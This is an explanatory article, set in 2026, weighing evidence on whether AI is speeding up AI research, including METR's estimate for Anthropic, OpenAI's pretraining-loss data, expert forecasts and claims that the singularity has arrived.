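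The amount of code is also a poor guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets from chatbots to directing agents that edit entire files. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and the same caution applies to the later 45-fold figure.

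In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of research and development as a whole in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and they may miss faults in a model from the same family. The figure doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of a fixed set of tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. It could go faster if Claude also helped with the other 74%, or slower if people spent the time they saved checking its work.

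OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked.

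*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains why this ratio does not mean research is three times as productive. An agent that spends a night retrying a failed job adds as much running time as one that finds a better training method. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

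These figures leave little doubt that AI is doing a growing share of the work, but they don't measure how much better the resulting models are. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counts lines of code and experiments as outputs, alongside an index of what the models can do. Only the index bears directly on whether AI is improving faster.

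### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On the public version, Epoch AI scores GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at about 159.

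The table compares the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level instead of doubling.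 METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The 80% figure is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain, and METR thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

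Anthropic's own public estimate, in a report published in August, had been slightly lower, describing the gain from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report was less definite, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

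Asking staff how much AI helps them is less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and because people struggle to judge such things accurately.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for METR's result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress on the ECI had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company therefore had one twofold speed-up, and both may have been caused by large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first speed-up, so they may not have caused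 the second.

Progress on a separate measure also sped up before AI agents did much research. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons had been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. For models from 2024 onwards, they doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Faster progress can therefore come from a new training method, without AI improving AI.

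Another pseudonymous writer, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. The data fit quite well if Anthropic's scores jumped once, when its Mythos models arrived, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report also named hiring as a major factor. Staff numbers were already growing before October 2025, so hiring would explain a faster pace only if it had itself sped up or brought in unusually good people. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted.

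Even so, dprkay thinks METR is probably right about the current pace, and that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 before reaching about twice that rate. Compounding would produce a rising pace like this. But the margins of error are wide, and there is only about a year of data since the change. In the growth model, even progress heading for an explosion looks much like ordinary growth for the first two years.

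### The sevenfold acceleration in pretraining

OpenAI's pretraining record shows a much larger change. In pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, a network learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports how well 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of the company's code after pretraining alone.

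The measure is the average loss per token, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". A model that gives the last word a probability of 0.20 has a loss of 1.61 for that word, and a better model that gives it 0.25 has a loss of 1.39.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), two METR researchers and a colleague fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the calculation. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further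 reduction in loss usually takes much more computing power than the last.

The ratio is so high partly because the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied its accumulated research and computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

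The delayed improvements would have lowered the loss by about 0.05 a year if they had arrived steadily from late 2022 to late 2026. The recent rate is only about three times that. Progress from a backlog would slow once the backlog ran out, whereas a compounding process would continue, so the next few models should help show which explanation is right.

Several other problems make the figure hard to interpret. Raschka wants the same results plotted against computing power, since a graph by date cannot show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. The test sample was also small, and OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

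Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's falling loss curve in December. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as a basis for limiting AI development.

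The reverse mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but two capability indices, ECI and METR's MCI, showed no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that predicts single tokens better may gain less than expected on tasks that allow long written reasoning. Until someone tests this explanation, the sevenfold faster fall in loss should not be read as an equal speedup in ability.

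OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the same post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it had in mathematics. The post's data do not show how much AI contributed to the fall in 2026.

AI systems that do AI research would also have to improve more than algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of methods and datasets dating from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given performance 12-fold, while better models and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The experiment was far smaller than a frontier training run, but it suggests that a self-improvement loop limited to model code would miss a large source of progress.

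### What compilers, tests and benchmarks contribute

This work uses symbolic components throughout. When an agent writes code for an experiment, a compiler or interpreter determines whether it runs, and a test suite may check whether it does what the researcher wanted. Benchmarks then score the trained model. Together, these checks provide much of the outside correction that a self-improving system needs.

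Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates how much symbolic tools, such as running code and tests, contribute to AI research. The obvious experiment would be to give the same model the same research tasks with and without those tools, then compare the models it produced. When ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results, it wrote that it was considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, but it has not yet released a test.

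Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress and found that three sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which did not, was based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. This is what one would expect if progress depended heavily on tools and repeated checking. But Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted settings, so the lack of tools may not be the reason.

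AI companies already had compilers and test suites in 2024, so these tools cannot explain the acceleration by themselves. The models have since become better at using them. Raschka describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer, as a main focus of work on reasoning in 2025 and 2026. Such programs may therefore have contributed both by helping to train the agents and by testing their work.

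METR's estimate also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. It is weaker evidence about research decisions that no test can settle, such as which question to pursue. Even clear tests become less useful over time. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

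In the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest, participants compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. Most of the records in 2025 improved on the last by less than 5%. In October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, more than all the earlier improvements since 2025 combined (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). The method gives the network hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Because the target stayed the same, the sixfold improvement is easy to verify. A trend line ending with this record would suggest that progress was speeding up dramatically, but the jump came from a single idea that may not lead to another.

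### Forecasts

Forecasts made in 2026 vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on the milestone arriving this century.

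Anthropic asked about a narrower achievement, a Nobel-level discovery. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of one by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the gap came mainly from different expectations of future progress. Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models, but they also work for a company whose value depends on that progress.

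The institute's date and the staff's answer can both be right, because a Nobel-level discovery requires AI to excel once in one field, while the institute's milestone must be met in every non-physical occupation. The institute's panel also answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic, and OpenAI's pretraining data.

Some researchers changed their forecasts in November. VentureBeat reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, moved forward a timeline he had held for nearly two decades. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

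Reactions to METR's assessment suggest that progress had surprised some specialists. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. Todd concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that research would plausibly be nearly fully automated by the end of that year.

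Such extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% a year later. Exponential growth between the same two figures would pass 100% in November 2026, which is impossible. The last few per cent may also be the hardest to automate, and could slow the rest.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

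Sam Altman declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. He called it the moment people used to discuss "in a very not serious way", but gave no test for it. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* defined the singularity as the point where AI becomes better than people at generating results. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, interpreted Altman similarly and thought the claim might be true, because AI had solved mathematical problems that people could not.

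By that definition, the case became stronger in the autumn, at least in mathematics. But the definition doesn't require AI to improve itself, so a model that solved every open problem in mathematics and never changed again would meet it.

VentureBeat judged in November that AI had "clearly" crossed a threshold but that a "post-human Singularity" had not begun, because people still set the research agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that two South African experts agreed on the test but disagreed about whether AI had passed it.

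The University of Sydney's stricter definition also requires repeated self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as needing little human intervention. OpenAI's own account of its research in September did not fit that description, because people still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.
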